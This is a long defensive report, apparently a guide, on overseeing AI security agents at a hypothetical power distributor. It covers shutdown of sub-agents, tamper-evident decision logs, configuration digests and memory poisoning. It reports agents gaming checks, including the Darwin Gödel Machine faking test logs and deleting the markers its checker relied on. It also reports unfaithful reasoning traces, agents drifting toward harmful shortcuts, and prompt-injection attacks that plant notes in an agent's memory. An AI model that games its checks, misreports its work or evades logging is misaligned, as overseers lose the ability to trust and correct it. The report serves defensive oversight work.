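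An analyst who began with step 3 might see the main agent disappear from the screen while three sub-agents kept working with valid keys. ASD's ACSC warns that operators cannot always see the sub-agents an agent has created. It recommends recording who delegated what to whom and giving every delegation an expiry time. Staff can use that record to follow the chain of delegation from the main agent, rather than having to examine every process and key that appeared after the agent started.

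Short-lived credentials limit the damage if staff miss a sub-agent during a shutdown. If tokens last five minutes and the login system refuses to renew them, the sub-agent loses access within five minutes. With one-hour tokens, it could keep isolating computers for most of an hour.

The distributor can test the sequence by planting a harmless sub-agent on another machine and a harmless scheduled job before a drill. Staff pass only if they find both and no command from the agent or its sub-agents takes effect during the next day. The test should use the night shift's accounts, because a shutdown that needs a permission only the day manager has will fail at night.

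A full shutdown is not always necessary. ASD's ACSC suggests automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. While an analyst investigates, the distributor could let its agent read and label alerts but not isolate anything. This would be a poor choice if the analyst suspected that an attacker was manipulating the agent, because the attacker could still use the labels to hide an intrusion.

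### Knight Capital and the legal duty to have an off switch

The US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because it could not stop its software quickly. The software did not use AI. Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but a technician had missed the eighth. The new code reused an old setting, which on the eighth server activated a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. That server then kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them.

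Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost about $10 million a minute, so a 12-minute decision would have cost over $120 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described other failures in its 2013 order against the firm. Before trading began, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm also had no written procedure for such an incident. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers malfunction as well. The loss would have been much smaller if they had stopped all eight servers before diagnosing the problem.

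An SEC rule from 2010 already required brokers to have automatic risk controls under their direct and exclusive control. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it, in its first case under the rule. Since January 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 has explicitly required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, and their compliance staff must always be able to reach someone who can use the switch. A companion regulation requires trading venues to have a kill function as well. In making these rules, regulators were responding to both Knight and the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

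The trading rules cover most of what a shutdown needs: a working channel, someone with authority, and a record of which program did what. But a kill switch cancels only orders that have not yet gone through. Knight Capital still owned billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares after its software stopped, and the distributor would similarly still have to deal with computers that had already been isolated. The distributor also needs a fallback because, unlike a trading firm, it cannot stop operating for a day. No equivalent legal duty applies to AI in cyber defence, since the override requirement in the EU AI Act mostly does not cover it.

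### The dispute over machine-speed defence

Some security practitioners think requiring human approval is itself a risk. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a defence that waits for a person to decide can act only as fast as that person, while an attacker may automate everything. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software vulnerability and the first observed attack on it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports similar doubts about human review from the Black Hat security conference, as companies prepare to run thousands of agents.

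The tracker's figures support faster patching, but they are weak evidence of how quickly an intruder moves once inside a network. If an intruder takes four hours to move through the distributor's network, a 14-minute approval is fast enough. The most extreme case, in which a grid must isolate a substation within milliseconds, comes from a scenario that Yazdinejad and colleagues call stylised. An operator should therefore measure its own times before concluding that people are too slow.

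The Cipher Brief also argues that much human review is already a formality. Its example is Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans who entered changes into US government cloud systems on behalf of more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding them. Review of this kind causes delay without adding safety. The data from coding agents support this argument where approval prompts are frequent and uninformative, but they are weaker evidence about an expert who handles one well-documented request a week.

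The main objection to removing people is that nobody may be able to answer for the result. After an outage, a regulator might ask who isolated a substation and learn that no person did. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that responsibility would then be spread among designers, operators, vendors and owners. They propose deciding in advance what the AI may do alone and when it must involve a person. It would have to ask for authorisation or reduce its authority when an action has lasted too long, its confidence is too low, the risk is too high or the effects reach someone else's network.

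In *The End of the Loop*, which is about military targeting, DiNapoli (2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" because it sets no minimum for what the person contributes. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only supervises if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli wants "meaningful human control", which people can exercise at different stages of a system's development and use.

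The two sides are closer than they first appear, because neither defends a person who approves everything. The Cipher Brief also calls for more responsibility to fall on those who decide what a system may do. The two sides still disagree about whether accepting responsibility in advance means anything in practice. It probably does if one named person signs each entry in the action catalogue and answers for every action taken under it, but if a committee signs the whole catalogue, nobody could easily end up being responsible.

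Both sides' arguments carry different weight depending on whether the operator can reverse the action:

| Action | Can the distributor reverse it? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office computer | Yes, within minutes | The agent, within limits that a named manager has signed |
| Cut a substation link for 30 minutes | Yes, if remote reconnection works | An engineer if there is time; otherwise the agent provisionally, with an engineer to confirm |
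| Block traffic from a neighbouring utility | Technically, but the neighbour may already have reacted | A person, after contacting the neighbour |
| Erase a server | Only with a good backup | A person, every time |
| Disconnect customers | Power can return, but some harm may be permanent | A person, or fixed protection equipment if there is no time |

The AI should act on the office computer without waiting for approval, since waiting gains little and may let an intruder spread. A person should decide what happens to the server, because a few minutes' delay there rarely matters as much as a wrong decision.

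The difficult cases are irreversible actions that cannot wait for a person. Electricity network operators have handled these for decades with protection relays, which disconnect faulty equipment within a fraction of a second. Engineers choose and test the settings beforehand, so people can be held responsible for what the relays do. An AI that chooses its own response is much harder to test beforehand. If no fixed rule would work, the operator can try to gain time, for example by removing remote access to the equipment, or accept that it cannot prevent every such attack.

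The problem is worse with offensive agents, because an operator cannot repair damage in someone else's network. A person should approve both the target and the permitted effects before such an agent starts, especially if it will later be out of contact. With agents like those planned for the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme, commanders would be able to rely only on prior approval, not on veto or shutdown.

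## Decision logs that cannot be altered unnoticed

A person can answer for an AI's action only if a reliable record shows what the AI did and who approved it. An intruder, an embarrassed manager or a misbehaving agent might change that record. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who checks it detect such a change, though it does not prevent one.

### What an entry must hold

An investigator should be able to reconstruct a decision without relying on the agent or on the memory of the people on shift. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes log entries that cover the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the data the agent used, the versions of its code, and any other agent that delegated the task.

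The hypothetical distributor's entries could follow a similar list. When its agent isolates the billing computer B-117, the permission gate might write this entry (all details invented):

| Field | Entry 48,213 |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 02:14:09 UTC, by the gate's clock |
| Agent identity | soc-agent-1, confirmed by its signature |
| Model and configuration | Model version 4.2; instructions version 31; action catalogue version 12 |
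| Inputs | Alert 1017 and 14 log lines, stored separately, with their hash |
| Requested action | Isolate computer B-117 for four hours |
| Gate's answer | Allowed: B-117 is on the office list and two of the five permitted computers are offline |
| Human decision | None required |
| Result | The network switch confirmed the isolation |

The version numbers matter because the distributor may have changed the model or the catalogue by the time anyone investigates. The inputs have to be exact copies, since the original log lines may no longer exist. All the clocks need to agree, or an investigator cannot match this entry to the switch's log. When B-117 reconnects at 06:14, the gate writes a new entry instead of adding to this one, because any later change to an entry has to count as tampering.

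### Hash chains

A hash chain makes each entry's hash depend on all the entries before it. For entry number i, the logging software computes:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_(i−1) is the chained hash of the previous entry. The chain starts from a fixed value. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to prove when documents existed.

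Suppose an intruder edits the second of three entries to hide which computer was offline. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert 1016 labelled "suspicious" | a41c | Unchanged | a41c |
| 2 | B-117 isolated | 5e09 | B-171 isolated | d7f2 |
| 3 | Alert 1018 labelled "benign" | 83bb | Unchanged | 0c66 |

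Anyone who recomputes the chain gets d7f2 for entry 2, but the log contains 5e09. If the intruder also replaces 5e09 with d7f2, the mismatch moves to entry 3, even though the intruder did not change that entry's text. Deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain in the same way.

The intruder can get around this by recomputing every later hash, which takes a computer seconds and leaves the forged chain consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log of authorisation decisions, notes that only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere can expose a complete rewrite. If the distributor sends its latest hash to an outside party every ten minutes, an intruder can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of entries undetected.

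An attacker can alter or delete the last entry in a hash chain unnoticed, without rewriting the whole chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain exposed both kinds of tampering at every position except the final entry, because no later hash depended on it.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains are also inefficient to check. To prove that an entry belongs to a chain, the log's owner has to supply data for every later entry. In a log of a million entries, that means half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

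A Merkle tree reduces this to a few hundred bytes. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This "root" depends on every entry in the log.

With eight entries, the owner can prove that entry 3 is in the log by supplying three hashes:

1. The hash of entry 4, which the checker combines with the hash of entry 3.
2. The combined hash of entries 1 and 2, which gives the hash of entries 1 to 4.
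3. The combined hash of entries 5 to 8, which gives the root.

If the result matches the root the checker already has, this inclusion proof shows that entry 3 is in the log and unchanged. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so proving one entry in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the entries in the log at the last check have not been changed. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The owner supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes the saved root together with it and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged. Logs of other sizes can take more hashes, but the proof for a million entries is well under a kilobyte.

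*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) develops a version of both proofs for logs whose owner nobody trusts. In a log of 80 million events, the paper's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, far more than the distributor needs.

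Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google specified in 2013, applies the same idea to the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Public logs list the certificates, so a website's owner can find one issued to an impostor. Each log regularly publishes a "signed tree head" containing the root, the number of entries, the time and the log's signature. Because of the signature, the log's owner cannot later deny having published that root. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates.

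These proofs help only if someone requests them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an owner who knows nobody will check a particular tree head can tamper with the entries it covers. But random checks are often enough. If an auditor checks one tree head in ten, an owner who tampers with 30 tree heads has about a 4% chance of escaping detection (0.9³⁰).

### Entries that were false when written

Hashes and signatures prove that an entry has not changed since it was written, but not that it was true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by modifying the harness of aider, a coding tool, to write false records. The harness is the software that runs the model and records what happens. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 records passed hash-chain verification.

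The distributor should therefore have the gate write the log, since the gate receives each request and approves or denies it. DeBardeleben (2026) states in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor. Current software mostly does not follow this principle. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

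Approvals need the same separation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent emails a document after its chat window records that a user clicked "confirm". The company's policy requires a person to approve the exact recipient and attachment through a separate authorisation server, but that server has no such approval. The agent's record shows only that someone using the user's account clicked a button.

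At the distributor, the gate would record the engineer's approval, the name of the substation link and the 30-minute limit, but no approval record can show whether the engineer understood the request.

If an intruder takes over the gate's machine, nobody can trust the log entries it writes from then on, though copies of tree heads held elsewhere will still reveal changes to earlier entries. The gate can also record the agent's stated reasons, such as that B-117 was compromised, but it cannot confirm them.

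### Missing entries

A log that no one has altered can still be incomplete. Dai and colleagues found this when they ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. Its harness accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this and one other reason left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the records revealed them.

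Careful reading is a poor way to find such gaps. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

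Comparing the record with a second, independent log worked much better. The researchers logged the traffic between harness and model from outside the harness, then looked for anything that appeared in only one log. In one set of runs, with rules fixed beforehand, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. All the runs were coding tasks in a sandbox the researchers controlled. An agent can act through more routes on an operator's network, so logging them all will be harder.

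The distributor already has independent logs, because its network switches and alert software keep their own. TechRadar recommends relying on the receiving system's log and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. The target of an attack may have the best evidence. For example, Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions by the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July 2026.

A program could compare the gate's entries with the switches' logs every night and flag any isolation that appears in only one of them. If an isolation is only in a switch's log, the agent may have found a way around the gate. If it is only in the gate's log, the command may have failed, or someone may have changed the switch's log. The comparison works only if the agent has its own account. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, an email was missing from the agent's log, and it is impossible to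 tell from the records whether the agent or a person using the same account sent it.

Zhao and colleagues also show that disproving a claim about an agent takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the approval log is complete, a single cut with no recorded approval disproves the claim that an engineer approves every cut. To support the claim, the distributor needs independent records that would have revealed any unapproved cut. Signing and hashing will not support it if the agent could have cut a link without leaving a trace in those records.

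### Different logs for different people

After an outage, the distributor could show its regulator a log in which an engineer approved a cut, and show its insurer another in which nobody did. Each log could have a valid chain, tree and signature, so the regulator and the insurer would discover the deception only by comparing tree heads.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by forking a log at ten different points, creating a second version each time. Neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree exposed any of the forks, because each version was consistent with itself. Checking the versions against roots the researchers had published outside the system exposed all ten.

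The distributor therefore needs outside witnesses. It would send each tree head to two or three organisations, such as its regulator and a neighbouring utility. Each would sign the new tree head only after receiving a proof that it was consistent with the previous one. The regulator and the insurer would then accept only a log that matched the signed tree heads. The witnesses would learn almost nothing confidential because they would receive only hashes.

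A witness inside the distributor's own IT department would not be enough. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that an append-only log kept within the operator's own trust domain may reveal tampering, but outsiders must still trust the operator.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network, but consider it worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral witness in advance. A distributor has a regulator, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain.

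### Why a complete log may not explain a decision

A complete, accurate log shows what the agent did, but it may not show why. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text is often a poor guide to what influenced the answer, and an investigator who treats it as the explanation may be misled.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises two studies of whether models' stated reasoning is faithful. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints to the answer and found that the models mentioned using them in only 1–20% of cases. In 2026, Young tested 12 open-weight models and found that their stated reasoning was faithful in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Because the results vary so much between models, an operator should probably measure faithfulness in its own model.

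The reasoning can also look responsible while the model departs from its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models handled sources they tended not to report faithfully. In 65.1% of the traces from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the model justified departing from the source, for example by calling it misinformation. OpenAI's GPT-4o more often discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure from its content. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3% of its traces. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

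At the distributor, an agent could label an alert "benign" because of text an attacker planted, but record as its reason that the login came from a familiar address. An investigator who believed that explanation would look in the wrong place.

Recommendations differ on whether to log an agent's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, may contain private data, and may be covered by a vendor contract that forbids customers to keep it. ASD's ACSC recommends monitoring it and flagging discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. Keeping it seems worthwhile where the contract allows, because a discrepancy can be an early warning. Investigators should treat any discrepancy as a lead to check against other evidence.

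Rerunning the agent on the same inputs does not show for certain whether someone altered the log, because the agent's output can vary from run to run. Suppose the agent labels a certain alert "benign" in one of 20 runs on average and "suspicious" in the rest, and the log correctly records "benign". Ten reruns would all produce "suspicious" about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the investigator might wrongly conclude that someone had altered the log.

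A better test changes one input at a time. The investigator could run the agent 100 times with the suspicious log line and 100 times without it. If the agent chose "benign" 60 times with the line and five times without it, the line almost certainly influenced the label. The test requires the model version that made the original decision, so the distributor's contract should guarantee access to old versions for as long as the distributor keeps the log.

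### Volume, secrecy and retention

Storage is a minor problem for an operator of the distributor's size. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, each event took 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds to record. If the agent generates ten entries per alert, the distributor adds 12,000 entries a day and reaches a million in about 12 weeks. The entries take up 2.2 gigabytes a year, and saving 50 kilobytes of inputs for each alert adds about 22 gigabytes a year.

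ASD's ACSC warns that agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to extract useful information. Recording entries in fixed fields makes them easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain-text log for a particular safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search by field returned only the correct match. They wrote both the queries and the simulated incidents, so results in real investigations will be less clear-cut.

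The log is also a target for attackers because it may contain passwords, personal data and a detailed account of what the distributor's defences detect. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only hashes and basic details, such as the time and the tool's name, in the tamper-evident part. They store the contents elsewhere, with a separate encryption key for each event. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can then receive only the keys for those three. A court could still obtain the key from which the system derives a batch of others, so separate keys protect confidentiality mainly when the auditor cooperates.

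Encryption also allows old data to be erased without breaking the log. In *aiAuthZ*, the system clears the encrypted contents once they reach a set age but keeps the hashes and decisions, so the chain can still be verified. It logs the erasure as a new entry. Whether destroying data or keys satisfies privacy law depends on the country and on how much the remaining details reveal about a person.

Organisations have to keep logs for longer than it takes to discover an incident. TechRadar notes that they typically keep logs for 90 days, while OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system. An organisation with 90-day logs would have had six days after such a notification to copy the earliest evidence. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems is better but still short.

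The distributor should keep the switches' logs for as long as it keeps the gate's. If it keeps the gate's entries for two years but the switches' for only 90 days, nobody can check an incident more than 90 days old for missing entries.

### How SENTINEL-RL logs decisions

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system for security operations centres that separates choosing an action from explaining it. A small model trained by reinforcement learning receives a 64-number summary of the network around a suspicious computer and chooses one of five steps in the investigation. A language model then writes an explanation for the analyst, and a second language model checks that the system has cited enough evidence. A person must approve any change to the network.

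For each decision, the system logs the time, the state of the network, the chosen action, the decision model's version and confidence, and the evidence cited. A separate log records which analyst approved each action. Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe the main log as immutable and cryptographically signed.

This design makes decisions easier to reconstruct than in a system where a language model chooses the action. An investigator with the 64 numbers and the right version of the decision model can recompute how strongly it favoured each step. But one passage says that the log contains a hash of the network's state. A hash can confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but it can't be used to recover the state, so the system also has to save the state itself. The written explanation should not be treated as the cause of a decision, because a different model writes it after the choice.

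The tests covered other parts of the system:

- **Loading data:** it loaded 24 million login records in 14.2 minutes.
- **Raising alerts:** alerts took 2.31 seconds on average in 50 trials.
- **Detecting attacks:** on eight days of real network data with known test attacks, 91% of its detections were correct and it found 87% of the attacks.
- **Responding:** the median time from the first warning sign to an explained recommendation was 6.33 seconds.

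Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no test of the log. Nobody seems to have tried to alter or delete an entry, stop the logging or reconstruct an old decision. The paper also doesn't explain how the log would reveal a change or whether anyone outside the organisation holds a copy of its hashes. The missing tests are more serious because risk officers reportedly called the log the system's most critical asset, and did so repeatedly.

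### Testing a log

The distributor can test its log by deleting entries, halting the logger and reconstructing past decisions.

For the deletion test, a tester changes copies of the log in several ways, because each change tests a different safeguard:

| What the tester does | What should expose it |
|---|---|
| Deletes an entry from the middle | The hash chain |
| Deletes the newest entries | The number of entries in the witnesses' latest tree head |
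| Deletes an entry and recomputes all later hashes | The witnesses' earlier tree heads |
| Blocks an entry before the gate can write it | The nightly comparison with the switches' logs |
| Sends one witness a different version | A failed consistency proof, or a comparison between witnesses |
| Changes nothing | Nothing: any alarm is false |

Entries newer than the last tree head can still be altered unnoticed, so the test should measure how long entries stay unprotected. The tester should also check that a person responds to each alarm, since nobody at Knight Capital acted on its system's warning emails.

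The tester stops the logging service during a quiet period while the agent is working. The gate should block new actions within seconds and raise an alarm, leaving the fixed rules and the analysts to handle alerts. The stop button must keep working, because staff may need to shut down an agent that has itself disabled the log. An engineer must still be able to cut a substation link by hand.

The gate can pass this test only if it writes a short notice before it sends each command and the full entry afterwards. If it wrote only afterwards, it could crash after isolating a computer and leave no record of why. Investigators can use the notice to see that an action may have happened and where to look.

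If the agent cannot act without a log, attackers can also disable it by stopping the logger. That is acceptable if the fallback works. Letting the agent continue unlogged would be worse, because an attacker who controlled the agent could stop the logger and then act without leaving a record at the gate.

For the reconstruction test, the distributor picks 20 random decisions that are at least three months old and gives them to someone who was not on shift. Using only the logs and saved inputs, that person must work out what input the agent received, which versions were running, what the agent requested, why the gate allowed or refused it, who approved it and what happened. The sample should include decisions by an earlier model version. If all 20 can be reconstructed, the distributor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such decisions could not be (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

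Zhao and colleagues propose a harder version of the test, which they have not run. The tester would plant known violations in a complete set of records, remove a field, an entry or an entire independent log, and give investigators the rest. Investigators would score points for correct findings and for recognising when the remaining records are insufficient to answer the question. At the distributor, an investigator who found no approval for a cut would have to check whether the approval log for that hour was complete before blaming the agent.

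## Stopping the AI from changing itself

Each entry in the hypothetical distributor's log records the model version and instructions behind a decision. Those version numbers are useful only if the model and instructions haven't changed since the distributor assigned them. If the agent can alter itself, last month's test results may no longer apply, and nobody has approved the agent that is now running.

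An agent could change six things:

| What changes | How it happens | After a restart | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training software adjusts them as new data arrives | The change lasts if the software saves it | Read-only storage and no training software on the live machine |
| Memory | The agent, or a program watching it, saves notes for later tasks | The notes last, which is their purpose | Expiry, review and periodic reset |
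| Instructions and settings | The agent edits the file that holds its rules, or a setting such as a confidence threshold | The change lasts | Files that the agent can read but not write |
| Tools and code | The agent writes a script or installs a package | The change lasts if it is on disk | A list of approved tools and versions, and no right to install others |
| Permissions | The agent grants itself a role in the login system | The change lasts, even if staff rebuild the agent's machine | Permission records that the agent's account cannot edit |
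| Sub-agents | The agent starts another agent with its own instructions and memory | A sub-agent on another machine keeps running | Registration at the gate, no extra permissions and an expiry time |

Many of these changes survive a restart because they are stored in ordinary files that the agent loads again when it starts. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes these files in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Text files hold its persona, operating rules and memory, and a "skills" folder holds its tools. The skills can include scripts that run directly on the computer without a language model inspecting them.

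NIST recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. The distributor could start its agent each day on a new machine built from an approved copy, then delete the old machine. That would remove altered files, but it wouldn't revoke a role the agent had gained in the login system or stop a sub-agent running elsewhere. NIST also advises operators to map and restrict the ways an agent could persist, especially any route for copying the weights or running the model unmonitored.

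### Why frozen weights are not enough

Many deployed models do not learn while in use, so their weights stay the same. But a model's output also depends on its input, which includes its instructions, saved notes and tool results. Changing any of these can change what the agent does.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent saved strategies it learned over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Before those tasks, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its input, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked the agent, and its weights had not changed. The size of the drop may be specific to this model and these tasks.

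The researchers also gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of test cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the customer or the company. A service agent might offer refunds nobody had requested because refunds had pleased earlier customers. The distributor's agent could learn a similar shortcut if its notes recorded that analysts rarely reopen alerts it labels "benign".

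### Agents built to improve themselves

Some researchers deliberately build agents that rewrite themselves. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to a theoretical AI that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test:

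1. It picks an earlier version of itself from an archive, usually one that scored well.
2. That version reads the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. It edits its own code to make the improvement.
4. The new version takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The system could change its tools and its way of working, but not the model's weights or the process that selected versions. After 80 rounds, its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The rewritten agent also did better with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks where the original agent solved 19%. These models are old, but the results show how much an agent's abilities can change while the model's weights stay the same.

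The developers ran everything in a sandbox with time limits and found no malicious behaviour, but they did find cheating. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by the system's co-developer Sakana AI, reports that the agent sometimes faked a log showing its code passing tests it had never run. The agent later treated that log as evidence that the code worked.

The developers then asked the system to stop faking tool use. The agent's code put a marker in the log each time it used a tool, and checking code hidden from the agent used those markers to detect faked tool use. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that such cheating was more common when the agent could see the checking code. They caught it because the system kept a record of every change. An operator should therefore keep both the checks and the record of changes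 where the agent cannot edit them.

Later systems change themselves in other ways. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive all of a version's descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task. A check that runs only at start-up would miss Live-SWE-Agent's changes. New tools can also introduce security flaws. In Shao and colleagues' tests, agents built on leading models created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time.

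### Configuration digests

An operator can detect most changes to an agent by computing a digest, a single hash that covers the whole approved configuration:

D = H(h_weights || h_instructions || h_tools || h_policy)

Each h is the hash of one part, and "policy" means the action catalogue and other limits. At the distributor, the check would work as follows:

1. **Approval.** Two people review a configuration, and a program adds its digest to an approved list on the gate's machine.
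2. **Start-up.** A separate program recomputes the digest before the agent starts. The login system issues credentials only if the digest is on the list.
3. **Repetition.** The program recomputes the digest at intervals while the agent runs.
4. **Mismatch.** The gate refuses the agent's requests, the login system revokes its credentials, and the fixed rules and analysts take over.

Suppose someone lowers the agent's confidence threshold for closing an alert from 0.9 to 0.8. The digest changes completely, and the hashes of the separate parts show that the policy changed. The digest must also cover the list of files in each folder, or an extra script in the tools folder could go unnoticed.

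The distributor can check some parts more often than others. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so a disk that reads two gigabytes a second needs 70 seconds to load it. Instructions and tools load in well under a second. The distributor could check the instructions and tools every minute, and the weights at start-up and every night. A change to the instructions could then take effect for up to a minute, but the gate's limits would still apply during that time.

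The agent's own machine should not be the only source of the digest, because an intruder who controlled the machine could make it report the approved value. ASD's ACSC recommends cryptographic attestation, which can address this problem. In one common form, a security chip records hashes of the software as the machine starts and signs them with a key that the software cannot read. The gate checks the signature, which proves what the machine loaded, but an attacker may still be able to alter a program in memory afterwards.

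An agent's objectives can also drift during a long task, even if none of its files change. ASD's ACSC advises operators to compare the agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before the agent acts.

If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, the distributor can't hash the weights. It can instead ask for a fixed version and run the same 100 stored alerts through the model every day. A sudden shift in the labels would suggest that the vendor had changed something, but a small change might not show up. Authenticated updates are used to prove where a new model came from.

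To test the digest check, the distributor can change one character in each part of a copy of the system, add an unlisted script and swap in an older version of the instructions. The agent should refuse to start each time. A tester using the agent's account should also try to edit every file and permission the agent depends on.

### How attackers poison memory

A digest works only for things that should stay the same. An agent's memory changes whenever the agent saves a note, so the memory has no single approved value. The distributor could hash the memory after every change, but that would detect only notes altered after the agent saved them, not notes that an attacker had tricked the agent into writing.

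An intruder might plant text in a log that leads the agent to save the note "B-117 runs approved security tests". Security researchers call this memory poisoning. The log entry could be gone within weeks, but the agent might keep labelling alerts from B-117 "benign" because of the note. A poisoned note can affect every later task that uses it, whereas ordinary prompt injection usually affects one task.

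Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested such attacks on six recent models. The attacker could alter only a document that the assistant read, not its memory. An attack had to get through three stages, and the figures below are for notes meant to influence an agent's actions:

- **Writing:** when the model controlled its own memory, the attack planted the note in 97% of attempts on GPT-5.4 and 91.5% on GPT-5.5, but only 6.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.
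- **Retrieval:** in a later session, the memory system retrieved the note for 94–98% of tasks on a related topic and 13–18% of unrelated tasks.
- **Use:** once a related task had brought up the note, it influenced the agent's behaviour in 60–89% of cases.

The full attack succeeded in 3–66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. Even 3% is too high for the distributor, because an intruder who can write to its logs can keep trying. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an intruder who made 50 would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97⁵⁰).

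The tests used general-purpose assistants, so rates for security agents could differ. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also cautions that an earlier attack, which succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets, was tested mainly under idealised conditions. But when Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 of their successful attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, 24 worked on each.

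Telling the model to ignore such text helps, but not reliably. In tests of notes about the assistant's general behaviour, the strongest set of written warnings reduced successful writes on one model, Kimi K2.6, to 6.2%. An attack adapted to the warnings raised the rate to 64.6%.

An agent can perform well on normal work and still be vulnerable to poisoning. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten undefended agents were 91–97% accurate without poisoned notes, but poisoned notes steered 55–67% of their responses towards the attacker's goal. Poisoned notes that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those from users. This increases the risk for the distributor, whose agent gets most of its information from tools.

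### Expiry, review and reset

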